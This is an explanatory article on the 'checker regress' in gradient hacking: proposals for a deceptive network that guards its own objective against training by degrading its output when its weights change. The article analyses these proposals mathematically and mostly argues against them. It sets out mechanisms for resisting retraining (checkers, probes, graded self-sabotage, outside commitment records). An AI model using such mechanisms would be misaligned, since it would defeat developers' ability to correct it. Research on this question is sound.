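# The checker regress in self-protecting neural network designs

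## Background: gradient descent and the idea of a network that guards its own weights

The checker regress is a problem for a family of proposed neural network designs in which one part of the network checks whether certain weights have changed and, if they have, makes the network's output worse. Training changes weights in whatever direction improves the output, so it should leave the protected weights unchanged. But the checker is also made of weights, and training adjusts those too.

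The idea of a network that guards its own weights comes from AI safety research, where some writers worried that a model with its own aims might shield them from correction. Understanding the problem mostly requires a modest amount of calculus.

### How training changes a network

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how the calculation goes, and a large language model has billions of them. Training requires a loss, which is a score for how bad the outputs are on a set of examples. For a network that should output a number, the loss is often the squared difference between its output and the right answer.

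The partial derivative for a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases slightly and all the others stay fixed. Lowering the weight slightly reduces the loss if the derivative is positive, and raising it does if the derivative is negative. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives. Gradient descent, the standard method of training, multiplies each partial derivative by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. It then recomputes the gradient at the new weights and repeats the step.

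A hypothetical network with only two weights, u and v, is enough to show one step of gradient descent. The network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and for an input of 1 the right answer is 6, so the loss is (uv − 6)². If u starts at 2 and v at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The partial derivative of the loss is 2(uv − 6)v = −8 with respect to u and 2(uv − 6)u = −16 with respect to v. With a learning rate of 0.01, u rises by 0.08 to 2.08 and v rises by 0.16 to 1.16. The output is now about 2.41 and the loss about 12.87.

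Both weights moved in the same step, each by its own partial derivative. This is easy to lose sight of, because a partial derivative describes what would happen if its weight moved alone. Had u moved alone, the loss would have fallen only to about 15.37; had v moved alone, to about 13.54. Training did neither. In a real network billions of weights shift together, and a weight stays exactly where it is only if its own partial derivative is zero. (Everyday training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which is why writers on this subject usually speak of stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The rule for each weight is the same.)

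A subnetwork is a group of weights whose calculations do a recognisable job inside the larger network. In an image classifier, it might be the weights that detect whiskers. People draw the boundaries of a subnetwork for their own convenience. Gradient descent applies the same update rule to every weight, whether that weight helps to detect whiskers or to protect other weights. Developers can freeze chosen weights by leaving them out of the update, but they do this in the training code, outside the network.

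### The 2019 proposal

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered what would follow if training produced a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* from a Greek word for "below"), its objective the mesa-objective, and the training process that produced it the base optimizer. The mesa-objective may differ from the base optimizer's objective. In one of their toy cases, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have picked up the objective of reaching doors or of reaching red things, and its score in those mazes would be the same either way. They worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a capable network with the wrong objective behaves as if it had the right one.

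Such a network would have a reason to prevent training from changing its objective. A footnote in the paper suggested that it might do so by "making itself more brittle in the case where its objective gets changed". Hubinger (2019) returned to the footnote a few months later in *Gradient hacking* because almost nobody had discussed it. The term "gradient hacking" covers any case in which a model influences, through its own computation, how gradient descent changes it.

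In his scenario, developers have inspection tools that reliably detect deceptive thinking but are so expensive that they run them only once, after training. A deceptive model that knew this would expect to fail the inspection. It might therefore steer its own training towards a successor that behaves the same way without any of the thinking the tools detect. In the simplest method, described in the footnote, the model checks whether its objective meets some criterion and fails badly if the objective does not.

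Hubinger granted that training would probably delete the check if the model ever reached the point of failing because of it, but he said "the trick is never to actually get there". As long as the objective is intact, the check passes and does not increase the loss, so the loss creates no pressure to remove it. Any change to the objective, with every other weight held fixed, would make the model fail. The gradient should therefore never favour changing the objective, and the check should protect it without ever being triggered.

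This proposal has three parts. The *guarded weights* are the weights the design tries to keep unchanged, which here encode the objective. The *checker* is the part of the network that responds when they have changed, and the *coupling* is the link through which the checker makes the output worse. The checker and coupling together form a *guard*. The checker also needs a *reference*, a stored value or behaviour to compare the guarded weights with. *3 levels of threat obfuscation* (2023) describes a graded version, in which an AI system compares its policy with a reference policy that suits its goals, and sabotages its own performance more the further the two diverge. The mechanism does not require the guarded weights to encode an objective, or the network to have one.

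Much of Hubinger's argument rests on the condition that every other weight stays fixed. That is how mathematicians define a partial derivative, but it does not describe a training step. When someone suggested making a network robust to changes in single weights, the reply in Gao's *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021) was that gradient descent does not change a network one weight at a time. A step that spares the objective can still move the checker. A reviewer of Hubinger's post, writing as adamshimi, had a similar doubt: what ensures that each update does not slightly undermine the mechanism that protects the objective? Lasting protection, the reviewer thought, would seem to need a fixed point or some way for the mechanism to correct itself. (A check that fails only beyond a threshold has a further problem, since the gradient does not register a cliff some distance away.)

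### What Hubinger kept and what he gave up

By November 2022 Hubinger had told another writer by email that he no longer endorsed the example. He also became more sceptical of gradient hacking in general, or at least more specific about it. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) he judged it likely to be quite difficult, because a model would have to predict the effects of arbitrary changes to its own thinking and then rearrange that thinking so that the changes had the intended effects. He expected models to be unable to do this until they were well beyond human ability.

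He still took some versions of failing on purpose seriously. The same essay describes a model that has a general policy of keeping its pre-commitments and has committed to failing the training task if it notices that its goal has changed. He thought gradient hacking might be quite easy for a model that could record such commitments in a database, or one that could directly read and modify its own weights. The second case has little to do with gradients, and a commenter on the 2019 post had already suggested that a model able to rewrite its weights would be doing "just normal hacking".

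The database is related to an earlier point in *Thoughts on gradient hacking* (Ngo, 2021) about messages that persist from one training episode to the next. A model that has only just begun to hack its gradient has nearly the same weights as one that has not, so training could push it back. But a message that makes later versions more likely to continue hacking could change the loss permanently. Gradient descent changes only weights, so a note in a database stays as the model wrote it. However, the model's tendency to read and obey the note is still in its weights, and training can weaken it. An outside record therefore protects the reference but does not obviously protect the checker or the coupling.

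The term "gradient hacking" has been used more loosely since 2019. Starlight (2026), in *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?*, applies it to the idea that Claude 3 Opus, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, became unusually well aligned by influencing its own training. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, use the term only for direct manipulation of the loss landscape. They distinguish this from a model resisting reinforcement learning by limiting what it tries, which manipulates the data it learns from. A guard is a form of gradient hacking in this narrower sense.

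### Attempts to build one

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published example of a trained network in which a checker and a coupling hold chosen weights in place. There is little evidence for gradient hacking of any sort. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (March 2026), which examines whether a model could resist supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples with known answers), acknowledges that "we lack convincing empirical evidence". It also gives a reason to expect such resistance to be difficult. Researchers who deliberately train models to resist later modification control the optimiser and the data, yet further fine-tuning has still undone their work, and a model acting from the inside has fewer options.

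The most direct attempt was Gao's effort to write out by hand the weights of a reasonably ordinary network so that a subnetwork with a chosen objective would survive SGD. Gao's post summarises a long discussion at EleutherAI, a research group, which produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. In Gao's sketch, an enforcement mechanism spoils the output of an otherwise honest subnetwork. The design must prevent gradient updates to both the objective and the enforcement mechanism. Otherwise the objective drifts towards something easier to satisfy and eventually becomes a constant, which is no objective at all. The need to protect the enforcement mechanism as well as the objective is the checker regress in outline.

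The post *Challenge* (2023) sets the mathematical problem of designing a network that reads its own weights as input, computes its own gradient, and settles under training at suboptimal weights, returning to them after a small disturbance. One commenter proposed a layer that estimates the gradient and connects to nothing. The reply was that such a layer's weights do not affect the loss, so training would never correct a disturbance to them. Connecting the layer to the output creates another problem, because the layer must contain the right answer to compute the gradient, and training would teach the network to send that answer straight to the output. Nobody had posted an accepted solution by September 2026.

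Some people have tried to protect a behaviour without a checker. A commenter on Hubinger's post recalled training a network to misread handwritten 3s as 8s, or something similar, while keeping the gradients on those digits at zero. The commenter hoped this would leave almost no slope for later training to follow. Later training corrected the error anyway, though the commenter had not tried very hard to prevent this.

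The trained method most similar to a guard is probably SEAM, from *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025). It trains a language model so that the gradient for harmful examples points against the gradient for harmless ones. Someone who later fine-tunes the model to be harmful then damages its general ability as well. This is a kind of coupling between an unwanted change and worse output, but the designers create it through their training loss before release, and no separate part of the model monitors for the change. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing enforces defences of this general type after release. It tested six such defences, not including SEAM, and continued training left the model more harmful in all 72 defended runs.

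### The regress and the question it raises

A guard is also made of weights, which have their own partial derivatives, so training can weaken the checker or the coupling just as it can change the weights they protect. A second guard could protect the first, but it would also be made of weights and would seem to need a third.

The loss can be pictured as the height of the ground on a map whose coordinates are the weights, so that gradient descent always moves downhill. Hubinger wrote in his post that a model can hack its gradient without moving the valleys on this map; it only has to "create a ridge in the loss landscape" that turns the gradient in the desired direction. But the guard's weights are also coordinates on the map, so a ridge that blocks the way when only the guarded weights move may have a path around it when the checker or the coupling moves too.

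At a local minimum, no small change to the weights, including the guard's own, lowers the loss, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged. A guard that turned its own position into a local minimum would stop the regress there. The 2019 proposal was meant to provide stronger protection that did not depend on moving any minimum. The question is whether the regress can end anywhere other than at a local minimum.

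## The parts of the design: noticing a change and making the output worse

A guard has to detect that the guarded weights have changed and then raise the loss. Both steps are hard because an ordinary network has no direct access to its own weights, and a smooth loss cannot jump as soon as a weight changes.

### What a checker can read

A forward pass is one run of the network on an input. In each layer, every neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and passes on a result, called its activation. The next layer receives the activation but not the weights that produced it. A checker built from later neurons therefore has to infer the weights from their effects on the activations.

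If a neuron outputs wx and the checker also receives x, dividing the output by x gives w. But a neuron with a thousand incoming weights still produces only one number per input, so the checker would need a thousand suitably different inputs to recover them all. With fewer, it misses some changes. Suppose a neuron has weights 1 and 2 and the checker tests it only on the input (1, 1). The output is 3, and it is still 3 if training moves both weights to 1.5.

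Protecting weights requires less of a network than steering them. To steer its own training, a network would have to compute its gradient, including the gradient of the part doing the computing, and update its record of where it started after every step. To protect weights, it needs a fixed reference, a measure of the guarded weights' current values, a comparison of the two, and a way to make its output continuously worse as the difference grows. It must also be good enough at its task to produce an answer that is reliably worse. A model that devised the scheme itself would also need a goal to protect and some knowledge of gradient descent, but a guard wired in by hand would not. The comparison is the difficult part, because it has to happen somewhere in the network and that place is hard to check.

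One way to measure the guarded weights is to run a fixed input, or probe, through them and compare the result with a stored answer. Engineers already do this from outside the network. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes a customer who uploads a model to a cloud service and wants to know whether anyone has altered it. The customer prepares a few slightly modified inputs whose outputs are unusually sensitive to the weights, records the original outputs, and later sends the same inputs to the service. Fewer than ten queries were enough to detect tampering more than 99% of the time. Small changes to a neuron's weights can stay hidden if the neuron outputs zero on a probe, so *VerIDeep* selects probes that together activate as many neurons as possible.

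A guard would have to do the same thing inside the forward pass. The network would store the probe in its own weights and run the guarded part twice, once on the probe and once on the real input. This is possible in an architecture that applies the same weights repeatedly. A recurrent network does so at each step, and a transformer, the design behind most language models, does so at each position in a text. A plain feedforward network uses each weight only once per pass, so it cannot run the guarded part a second time.

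A probe also protects only the behaviour on the probe. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is a serious weakness in the cloud setting, where a dishonest provider who recognises the probes can answer them with the original model and all other queries with the altered one. It defines an input's sensitivity as the probability that a modification drawn from a given set changes the model's predicted label. If the probes are more sensitive than genuine inputs by Δ on average, the provider can in principle tell the two apart with a balanced accuracy of at least (1 + Δ)/2, where guessing gives one half. Across 270 modified image classifiers, Δ averaged 0.42 for the most sensitive of five probe-making methods and 0.06 for the least, which guarantees accuracies of about 71% and 53%. Practical detectors used more clues and did far better, recognising between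 96% and 100% of the probes when the provider knew which method the customer was using.

Gradient descent can bypass the checker even though it has no intent to cheat. A change does not trigger the checker if it alters how the guarded part handles training inputs but leaves its answer to the probe unchanged. Such changes are probably easier to find the more the probe differs from ordinary inputs, and sensitive probes do differ from them.

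A second copy of the guarded part avoids this problem, because the checker can compare the two on any input the network receives. But the copy doubles the size of the guarded part, and it is also made of trainable weights, so training may change both versions together.

### Giving the network its weights as input

The mathematical problem in *Challenge* skips the inference and gives the network its own weights along with the data. If a network with a million weights reads all of them, a single neuron in its first layer already needs a million connections, so the whole network needs more connections than it has weights. *Challenge* therefore permits weight sharing, in which many connections use the same trainable number. A commenter thought it unrealistic to give a network all its own weights, and suggested that in practice it would more likely get partial clues from its own behaviour, perhaps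 through a short summary of how it responds to various inputs, which is close to a probe.

*A toy model of gradient hacking* examines how much a component could do if it could read its weights without any extra machinery. It describes a mixture of a good component, which has zero loss and a share s of the mixture, and a bad component, which has the remaining share, 1 − s. The total loss is the average of their two losses, weighted by share. Suppose the bad component reads s and fails more as s grows, so that its loss is (ε + δ)/(1 − s) − δ, where ε and δ are small positive numbers. Multiplying by its share gives a total loss of ε + δs. This rises with s, so gradient descent shifts the mixture towards the bad component, even though the good one alone would have zero loss.

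The result depends on two generous assumptions: training adjusts only the shares, not the inner weights of either component, and the bad component has perfect information about its share. When a commenter objected, the post's author agreed that the model does not explain how such a component could arise or carry out its strategy.

Another commenter suggested a way for a network to measure at least one number about its weights. The designer would choose a weighted sum of all the weights and train a recurrent network to output its current value alongside the normal task. (If the sum settled down during training, the network could just learn the constant.) Without recurrence, a late layer might still estimate a sum of the weights in earlier layers. But information in a feedforward network travels only forwards, so the checker comes after the layers it checks, and the coupling comes after the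 checker. Nothing after them checks their weights, so training could alter both undetected.

In some architectures, the network can read its own weights. *Programming Patterns in Dataflow Matrix Machines and Generalized Recurrent Neural Nets* (2016) describes a network with a special neuron, Self, whose output is the network's table of connection weights. Other neurons can take that table as an input and add updates to it. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) built a weight matrix that rewrites itself as it runs, and tested it on learning from few examples and on procedurally generated games. A checker in a network like these could compare weights directly, unlike a checker in an ordinary language model.

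### Networks that output, describe or edit their own weights

A neural network quine is a network that outputs its own weights, named after computer programs that print their own source code. The counting problem arises here too, because a network has more weights than outputs. A final layer with A inputs and B outputs already has AB weights. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, therefore had the network output one weight at a time. The input is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks a position in the network, and the output should be the weight at that position. The list needs one entry for each trainable weight, so making the connections from it trainable would have added more weights than the list has entries. Chang and Lipson used fixed random numbers for those connections instead.

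The copies were imperfect. The network had 20,100 trainable weights, and ordinary optimisation reduced the average error per weight only from 0.067 to 0.040. Alternating between optimisation and overwriting the weights with the network's own predictions reduced it to 0.0065. Overwriting alone quickly drove every weight to zero, which makes a perfect but useless quine. A quine that was also trained to recognise handwritten digits reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for an identical network that learned only the digits. However, the quine's self-copying got steadily worse after the first few epochs.

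This is discouraging for guards, because training sacrificed self-copying to the task even though Chang and Lipson's loss explicitly rewarded self-copying, and a guard gets no such reward. A more basic problem is that a quine cannot measure its current weights, as a checker must. Its output for a given weight is what it learned to output in training, so if somebody changes that weight by hand, the output does not change to match, except by accident. A quine therefore supplies a reference, and something else has to measure the current weight. In these experiments, the training code did that. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) makes a related criticism, that quines depend for their replication and training on outside machinery they do not produce.

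Perhaps a network could learn to detect changes from its activations. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open-weight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. None answered better than chance. Yet a linear classifier using the same activations detected the alterations with between 75% and 95.8% accuracy, and a model that Ferrara fine-tuned to report them did so almost perfectly. The activations therefore contained the information, but the models did not use it without training. Because Ferrara altered activations and not weights, the result is only indirect evidence about a checker for weights.

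*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to what the design needs. It trains an adapter, a small set of add-on weights, that enables a fine-tuned model to describe in words what the fine-tuning changed, including behaviours that appear only after a trigger phrase. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains how such adapters are made. Researchers fine-tune one base model into many versions, then use labelled examples to train the adapter to make each version answer questions about its own change correctly. Other researchers train separate predictors that take a model's weights as data. *Imprint Reader* (2026) surveys this work, which has predicted a model's test accuracy and reconstructed some of its training examples. All of these methods need people to supply altered models or labels. Ordinary training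 supplies neither, so it is unlikely to produce a checker in this way.

In November 2026 a language model found and partly repaired a fault in a copy of its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its weights through a Python session, with up to 200 runs of code and 20 test runs of itself. They blocked gradients and optimisers. The model's best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had not encountered. In a second task, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with noise, which cut the copy's accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The model compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with a typical one, found a matrix where the ratio was 1,397, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. Accuracy recovered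 to 33%. Capping only the matrix it had singled out gave 55%. Three smaller models from the same family repaired nothing.

The experiment shows that a large enough model can diagnose its own weights when it has tools, but a checker has to work under much tighter conditions. The model read its weights in Python over many turns of conversation, outside any forward pass. The weights that did the reasoning never changed during a session, and in the repair task the undamaged model examined the damaged copy. The damage was also crude enough to notice without a reference, whereas a training step shifts many weights slightly and leaves them all looking typical. Finally, no training was running to counteract the repair.

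### Checking performance instead of weights

Gao's sketch in *Obstacles to gradient hacking* describes a network that doesn't read its own weights. The network contains an honest subnetwork, which tries to do the training task, and a malicious one, which learns a different task. Two functions, also stored in the network's weights, turn each training example into a question and a target answer for the malicious subnetwork. For example, if the training task is to classify scientific papers, one function could extract a paper's body and the other its abstract, and the malicious subnetwork would learn to summarise. The network measures how far the malicious subnetwork's summary is from the abstract, and an enforcement mechanism perturbs the honest subnetwork's output in a way that depends on this error.

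The two functions and the error calculation serve as a checker, and the enforcement mechanism is the coupling. But in this design, training is supposed to change the malicious subnetwork by making it better at its own task. The two functions and the enforcement mechanism have to stay the same, and no part of the network measures whether they have. They also have to let the gradient pass through to the malicious subnetwork without the gradient changing them.

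In a follow-up, *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, Gao explained why the first attempt had stalled. Changing the weights moves the network to another point on the map of the loss described earlier but doesn't change the map, at least when the training data are fixed. A guard can shape only a slice of the map, which is the loss as a function of the other weights while the guard's own weights stay fixed. As its own weights drift, the slice changes too. Gao had been looking for a clever way to protect the guard's weights, but came to think that the difficulty was fundamental.

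### Changes that leave the function alone

Some changes to a network's weights have no effect on what it computes. The most common simple neuron, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias. It outputs the total if the total is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the total doubles the output. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives a short proof that this works for any positive factor. Each neuron in a hidden layer can have a different factor, as *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) notes, but the output layer can't be rescaled this way because no later layer can compensate.

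A ReLU neuron with no bias, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 contributes 6x for positive x. It still contributes 6x if the weights are changed to 4 and 1.5. If the checker works from the output of the guarded part, it can't detect this change by probing or by comparison with a second copy.

A checker connected to the point between the two weights, where the activation has risen from 2x to 4x, can still fail to detect the change. This connection is another of the neuron's outgoing connections and has its own weight. If that weight also halves, the checker receives the same input as before. This is a special case of a result in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026), which shows that once every outgoing connection has compensated, each later neuron gets the same total input and the output is unchanged.

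Training does not push the weights towards such changes by itself. Moving along one of these directions leaves the loss the same, so the gradient is at right angles to it, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains. As a result, for a neuron with a single incoming weight u and a single outgoing weight v, u² − v² stays constant under gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise. The same holds for the two-weight network worked through earlier, which began with u = 2 and v = 1, so u² − v² was 3. After one real step, the weights were 2.08 and 1.16 and u² − v² was about 2.98, because finite steps break the rule slightly. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) studies how such rules fail at the edge of stability, where the steps are large enough to make training oscillate.

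Weight decay, the common practice of shrinking every weight a little at each step, breaks the rule more directly. Among all pairs of weights whose product is 6, it pushes towards the pair with the smallest sum of squares, about 2.45 and 2.45. It could move the neuron's weights from 2 and 3 to that pair without ever changing the function.

Whether the checker has failed in such a case depends on what the guard is for. If the weights encode an objective, a network with weights of 4 and 1.5 has the same objective as before. The commenter on *Challenge* who proposed partial clues also proposed judging a gradient hacker by its function and accepting any weights that compute it. That seems right, since activations only carry information about what weights do. However, a change that leaves the function the same can still affect later training. For a given error in the output, the slope for the incoming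 weight is proportional to the outgoing weight, and the slope for the outgoing weight is proportional to the incoming weight. The ratio of the first slope to the second is 3 to 2 before the rescaling and 1.5 to 4 after it, so training now changes the outgoing weight faster.

### Failing suddenly, at random or gradually

The base loss is the loss the network would have if no guard were harming its output. The penalty is the extra loss that a guard causes. To produce a penalty, the coupling has to make the output worse, not just different. For example, if the right answer is 6 and the network outputs 5, adding 1 corrects the answer. If the network's error is e and the coupling adds b to the output, the squared error becomes e² + 2eb + b², and the middle term may be negative. Over many examples, the middle term averages to zero if the errors do, which leaves an average penalty of b². Otherwise,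 the coupling needs some information about the right answer.

Ngo's *Thoughts on gradient hacking* considers an agent that wants to resist a change training is making to one of its traits. As the trait increases, the agent could fail badly once it passes a sharp threshold, perform gradually worse, or become gradually more likely to fail badly.

In a small hypothetical model, a single guarded weight w starts at its reference value of 0, the base loss is (w − 1)²/2, and the learning rate is 0.01. Without a guard, training moves w towards 1, and the first step is 0.01.

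Suppose the network fails as soon as w exceeds 0.05. The slope doesn't change as w approaches the threshold, so the weight goes from 0.049 after five steps to 0.0585 after six. Ngo expected training to then bounce back and cross the threshold repeatedly until something else changed. Whether it does depends on how the penalty for failure varies with w. If failure adds a fixed amount to the loss, the slope is the same on both sides of the threshold, and training carries w to 1 with the network failing from the sixth step onwards. A bounce requires a penalty that increases with w. If the penalty rises linearly from 0 to 1 as w goes from 0.05 to 0.06, the sixth step lands on a slope of about 99, and the seventh moves w back to about −0.93. After another 71 steps, w is on the ramp again, and the next step sends it back. The weight stays below 0.06, but the guard has moved it much further from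 its reference than the first few training steps did.

Ngo thought that a rising probability of failure would behave much like a threshold, because a reinforcement learning algorithm learns only from the rewards the agent actually receives, and those don't change until the first failure. This is right when failures are rare and training uses few episodes at a time. If the chance of failure is 1%, a batch of 100 episodes contains no failure about 37% of the time. But over enough episodes, standard methods do estimate the slope of the average reward, provided that failing is one of the agent's randomly chosen actions. The effect is then more like a gradual failure with a lot of noise.

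Hubinger's original proposal called for something stronger than any of these, a loss that gets much worse as soon as the objective changes at all. The definition of a derivative rules this out wherever the loss is smooth. The derivative of a loss L at w is the limit of (L(w + h) − L(w))/h as h shrinks to zero, and the limit has to be the same whether h is positive or negative. If a tiny increase in w raises the loss at some rate, a tiny decrease must lower it at the same rate. A smooth loss can rise on both sides of a point only if its slope at the point is zero. (A penalty with a kink at the reference, such as one proportional to the absolute value of w, has no derivative there and escapes the argument.)

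A smooth penalty therefore adds nothing to the gradient while the guarded weight is at its reference value. If the base loss slopes there, training will move the weight.

### The standing cost of a smooth penalty

Failing by degrees is the most promising of Ngo's strategies, and the graded scheme in *3 levels of threat obfuscation* is essentially the same strategy. Ngo expected the weight to settle where the harm from failure balances the benefit of moving further, and the agent to keep failing in small ways. The size of those failures is easy to estimate.

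Let d be the distance of the guarded weight from its reference, in the direction training favours. Near the reference, moving by d lowers the base loss by about gd, where g is the steepness of the base loss. Let the penalty be kd²/2. The number k is its stiffness, which says how quickly the penalty's slope grows with distance. Together they change the loss by

−gd + kd²/2.

The slope of this expression is −g + kd. At d = 0 it is −g, the same as without the guard. It reaches zero at d = g/k, where the weight comes to rest. The penalty there is k(g/k)²/2, or g²/2k. The guard therefore stops the weight only after it has moved by about g/k, and a penalty of about g²/2k remains from then on.

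In the hypothetical model, g is 1. Its base loss flattens as w approaches 1, so the exact displacement is 1/(k + 1), slightly less than the estimate.

| Stiffness k | Displacement | Estimate g/k | Standing penalty | Estimate g²/2k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.00495 | 0.00505 |

A stiffer penalty holds the weight closer to the reference and worsens the output less, but the learning rate limits how large k can be. Each step multiplies the weight's distance from its resting point by 1 − 0.01(k + 1). At k = 99 this factor is zero, and w jumps to its resting point in one step. At k = 199 it is −1, and w swings between 0 and 0.01 indefinitely. Above k = 199 the swings grow and training diverges. The closest resting point at which gradient descent can settle in this model is therefore just over 0.005 from the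 reference, about half the first step training would have taken without the guard.

Hubinger replied to an earlier version of Ngo's post that he was mainly worried about deceptive models, which he expected to have more or less perfect loss. The base loss would then have no slope for the guard to resist. The guard would only have to counter SGD's random drift and its general bias towards some kinds of network, and he thought that failing by degrees "just straightforwardly works" against drift. The formulas partly support this. When g is zero, the displacement and the standing penalty are also zero, and the penalty's slope pushes a weight back towards its reference if noise has moved it away. But noise keeps moving the weight, so the average penalty is small but not zero. Ngo doubted that perfect loss was a relevant case, because advanced systems will face environments too complex for a perfect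 score, and developers can always set them harder tasks.

If the base loss does have a slope, the guard is always active. In the model with k = 99, the total loss at the resting point is 0.495. The penalty accounts for 0.00495 of that, and the rest is base loss that would disappear if w moved to 1. Any small weakening of the guard immediately lowers the loss and lets w move a little further. Ngo thought this pressure would most likely weaken either the agent's commitment to failing, which is damage to the coupling, or its ability to notice that training had changed it, which is damage to the checker.

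## The regress argument, premise by premise

The pressure to weaken a working guard is the starting point of the regress argument, which has three premises:

1. Training gives every weight that affects the output its own update.
2. While a guard is making the output worse, weakening its checker or its coupling lowers the loss.
3. Any further guard that might prevent this also consists of weights.

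If all three are true, adding guards only delays the outcome. However many there are, one of them has nothing protecting it. Training weakens that guard, then the guard it was protecting, and so on until it reaches the guarded weights. (This assumes that the guards form a line. Guards arranged in a loop would have no last member.)

### Every part of a guard gets its own update

Backpropagation computes a network's gradients by working backwards from the loss to find the partial derivative for every weight. A guard affects the loss through a series of connected parts, and training changes all of them in the same step: the connections that bring the checker its information, the checker's internal calculations, the coupling, the part of the network that the coupling disturbs, and the connections from that part to the output.

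A guard that somehow kept all its own weights fixed could still lose its effect, because training can change parts of the network outside the guard. For example, if the coupling adds 1 to a neuron's total, training can cancel this by lowering the neuron's bias by 1.

A weight stays constant only if its partial derivative is zero. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022) applies this condition to a single weight that encodes a model's objective, but every weight in the guard must also meet it, and Gao never found a design in which all of them meet it.

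The guard cannot block the gradient before it reaches the checker and coupling without also removing the protection. An operation called a stop-gradient passes numbers forwards but blocks slopes on the way back. The penalty affects the guarded weights only through a slope that travels back through the coupling and the checker, so a stop-gradient there would block that slope too. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* rejects stop-gradients for the enforcement mechanism for the same reason, since the subnetwork that the mechanism is supposed to train would no longer receive any gradient. A frozen weight stays fixed and still lets slopes pass through it, but only the training code can freeze it.

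The premise is specific to gradient descent. A genetic algorithm, for instance, makes random changes to whole networks and keeps the networks that score best. It does not calculate how much each weight contributed to the score, so a network that does well overall can keep a harmful part for some time. Plain gradient descent calculates each weight's contribution at every step. It also keeps no record of earlier steps, so a guard's past usefulness does not offset the harm it causes now.

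### How long a single guard lasts

The hypothetical model with one guarded weight needs only one change to show a guard wearing away. Its stiffness k was a fixed number, but in a real network the stiffness would depend on weights. Let k be c², where c is the strength of the coupling and training can change it. The loss is then

L = ½(w − 1)² + ½c²w².

The base loss, ½(w − 1)², is lowest at w = 1. The penalty, ½c²w², is zero when w is at its reference value of 0. Under gradient flow, each weight's rate of change is the negative of its partial derivative, which is (w − 1) + c²w for w and cw² for c. One unit of time corresponds to 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

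Suppose w starts at 0 and c at 3. Within half a time unit, w rises to about 0.1 and almost stops, because the slopes of the base loss and the penalty balance there. But c is now shrinking by 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 per time unit, which is its partial derivative. For any c, the slopes balance at w = 1/(1 + c²), and c then shrinks at a rate of c/(1 + c²)². The decline speeds up to 0.08 per time unit by the time c has fallen to 2.

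| Time | Guard strength c | Guarded weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| 35 | 0.1 | 0.96 |

The weight covers 95% of the distance to 1 in about 35 time units. Without a guard it would take 3. (The formula for the shrinking of c is slightly too fast near the end, when w lags behind its balance point. The table allows for the lag.)

Nothing in this model can stop the decline early. The partial derivative for c is zero only if c or w is zero, and when w is zero the base loss still pushes w up with a slope of 1. The only stationary point is therefore w = 1 and c = 0, where the guard is gone and the guarded weight has moved all the way.

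The guard still lasts more than ten times as long as the unguarded weight takes to move. This is because the penalty pulls w back with a slope proportional to its displacement, while the slope that wears away c is proportional to the square of the displacement, which is much smaller when the displacement is small.

A commenter on Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* thought something like this might rescue the proposal if the model's determination to fail was harder to change than its underlying goals, perhaps because changing it would make the model less competent in other ways. Ngo took a similar view in his own *Gradient hacking* (2022). He wrote that gradient descent will eventually change the weights behind the decision to interfere with training if there are no local optima. But if that decision comes from general reasoning and knowledge of the world, those weights may resist change long enough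 for the interference to have much larger effects elsewhere.

### A guard for the guard

A second guard can protect c by penalising any departure from its starting value of 3. If d is the strength of this guard, the loss becomes

L = ½(w − 1)² + ½c²w² + ½d²(c − 3)².

If d also starts at 3, the guarded weight settles near 0.1 as before, and the downward push on c is again 0.03. The new penalty resists with a slope of 9 times c's displacement, so c settles only about 0.0033 below 3. But the penalty resists only when c is displaced, and this displacement gives d a partial derivative of 3 × 0.0033², or about 0.000033.

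So d shrinks, but very slowly. It is still about 2.6 after 10,000 time units and 1.7 after 20,000, by which time c has fallen only to 2.99. As d gets smaller, c has to move further to produce the same resistance, so d shrinks faster. Once d falls to about 0.28, c no longer has a resting place near 3. The guard on c then fails, and w moves to 1 soon afterwards. The whole process takes about 22,000 time units, or 2.2 million steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

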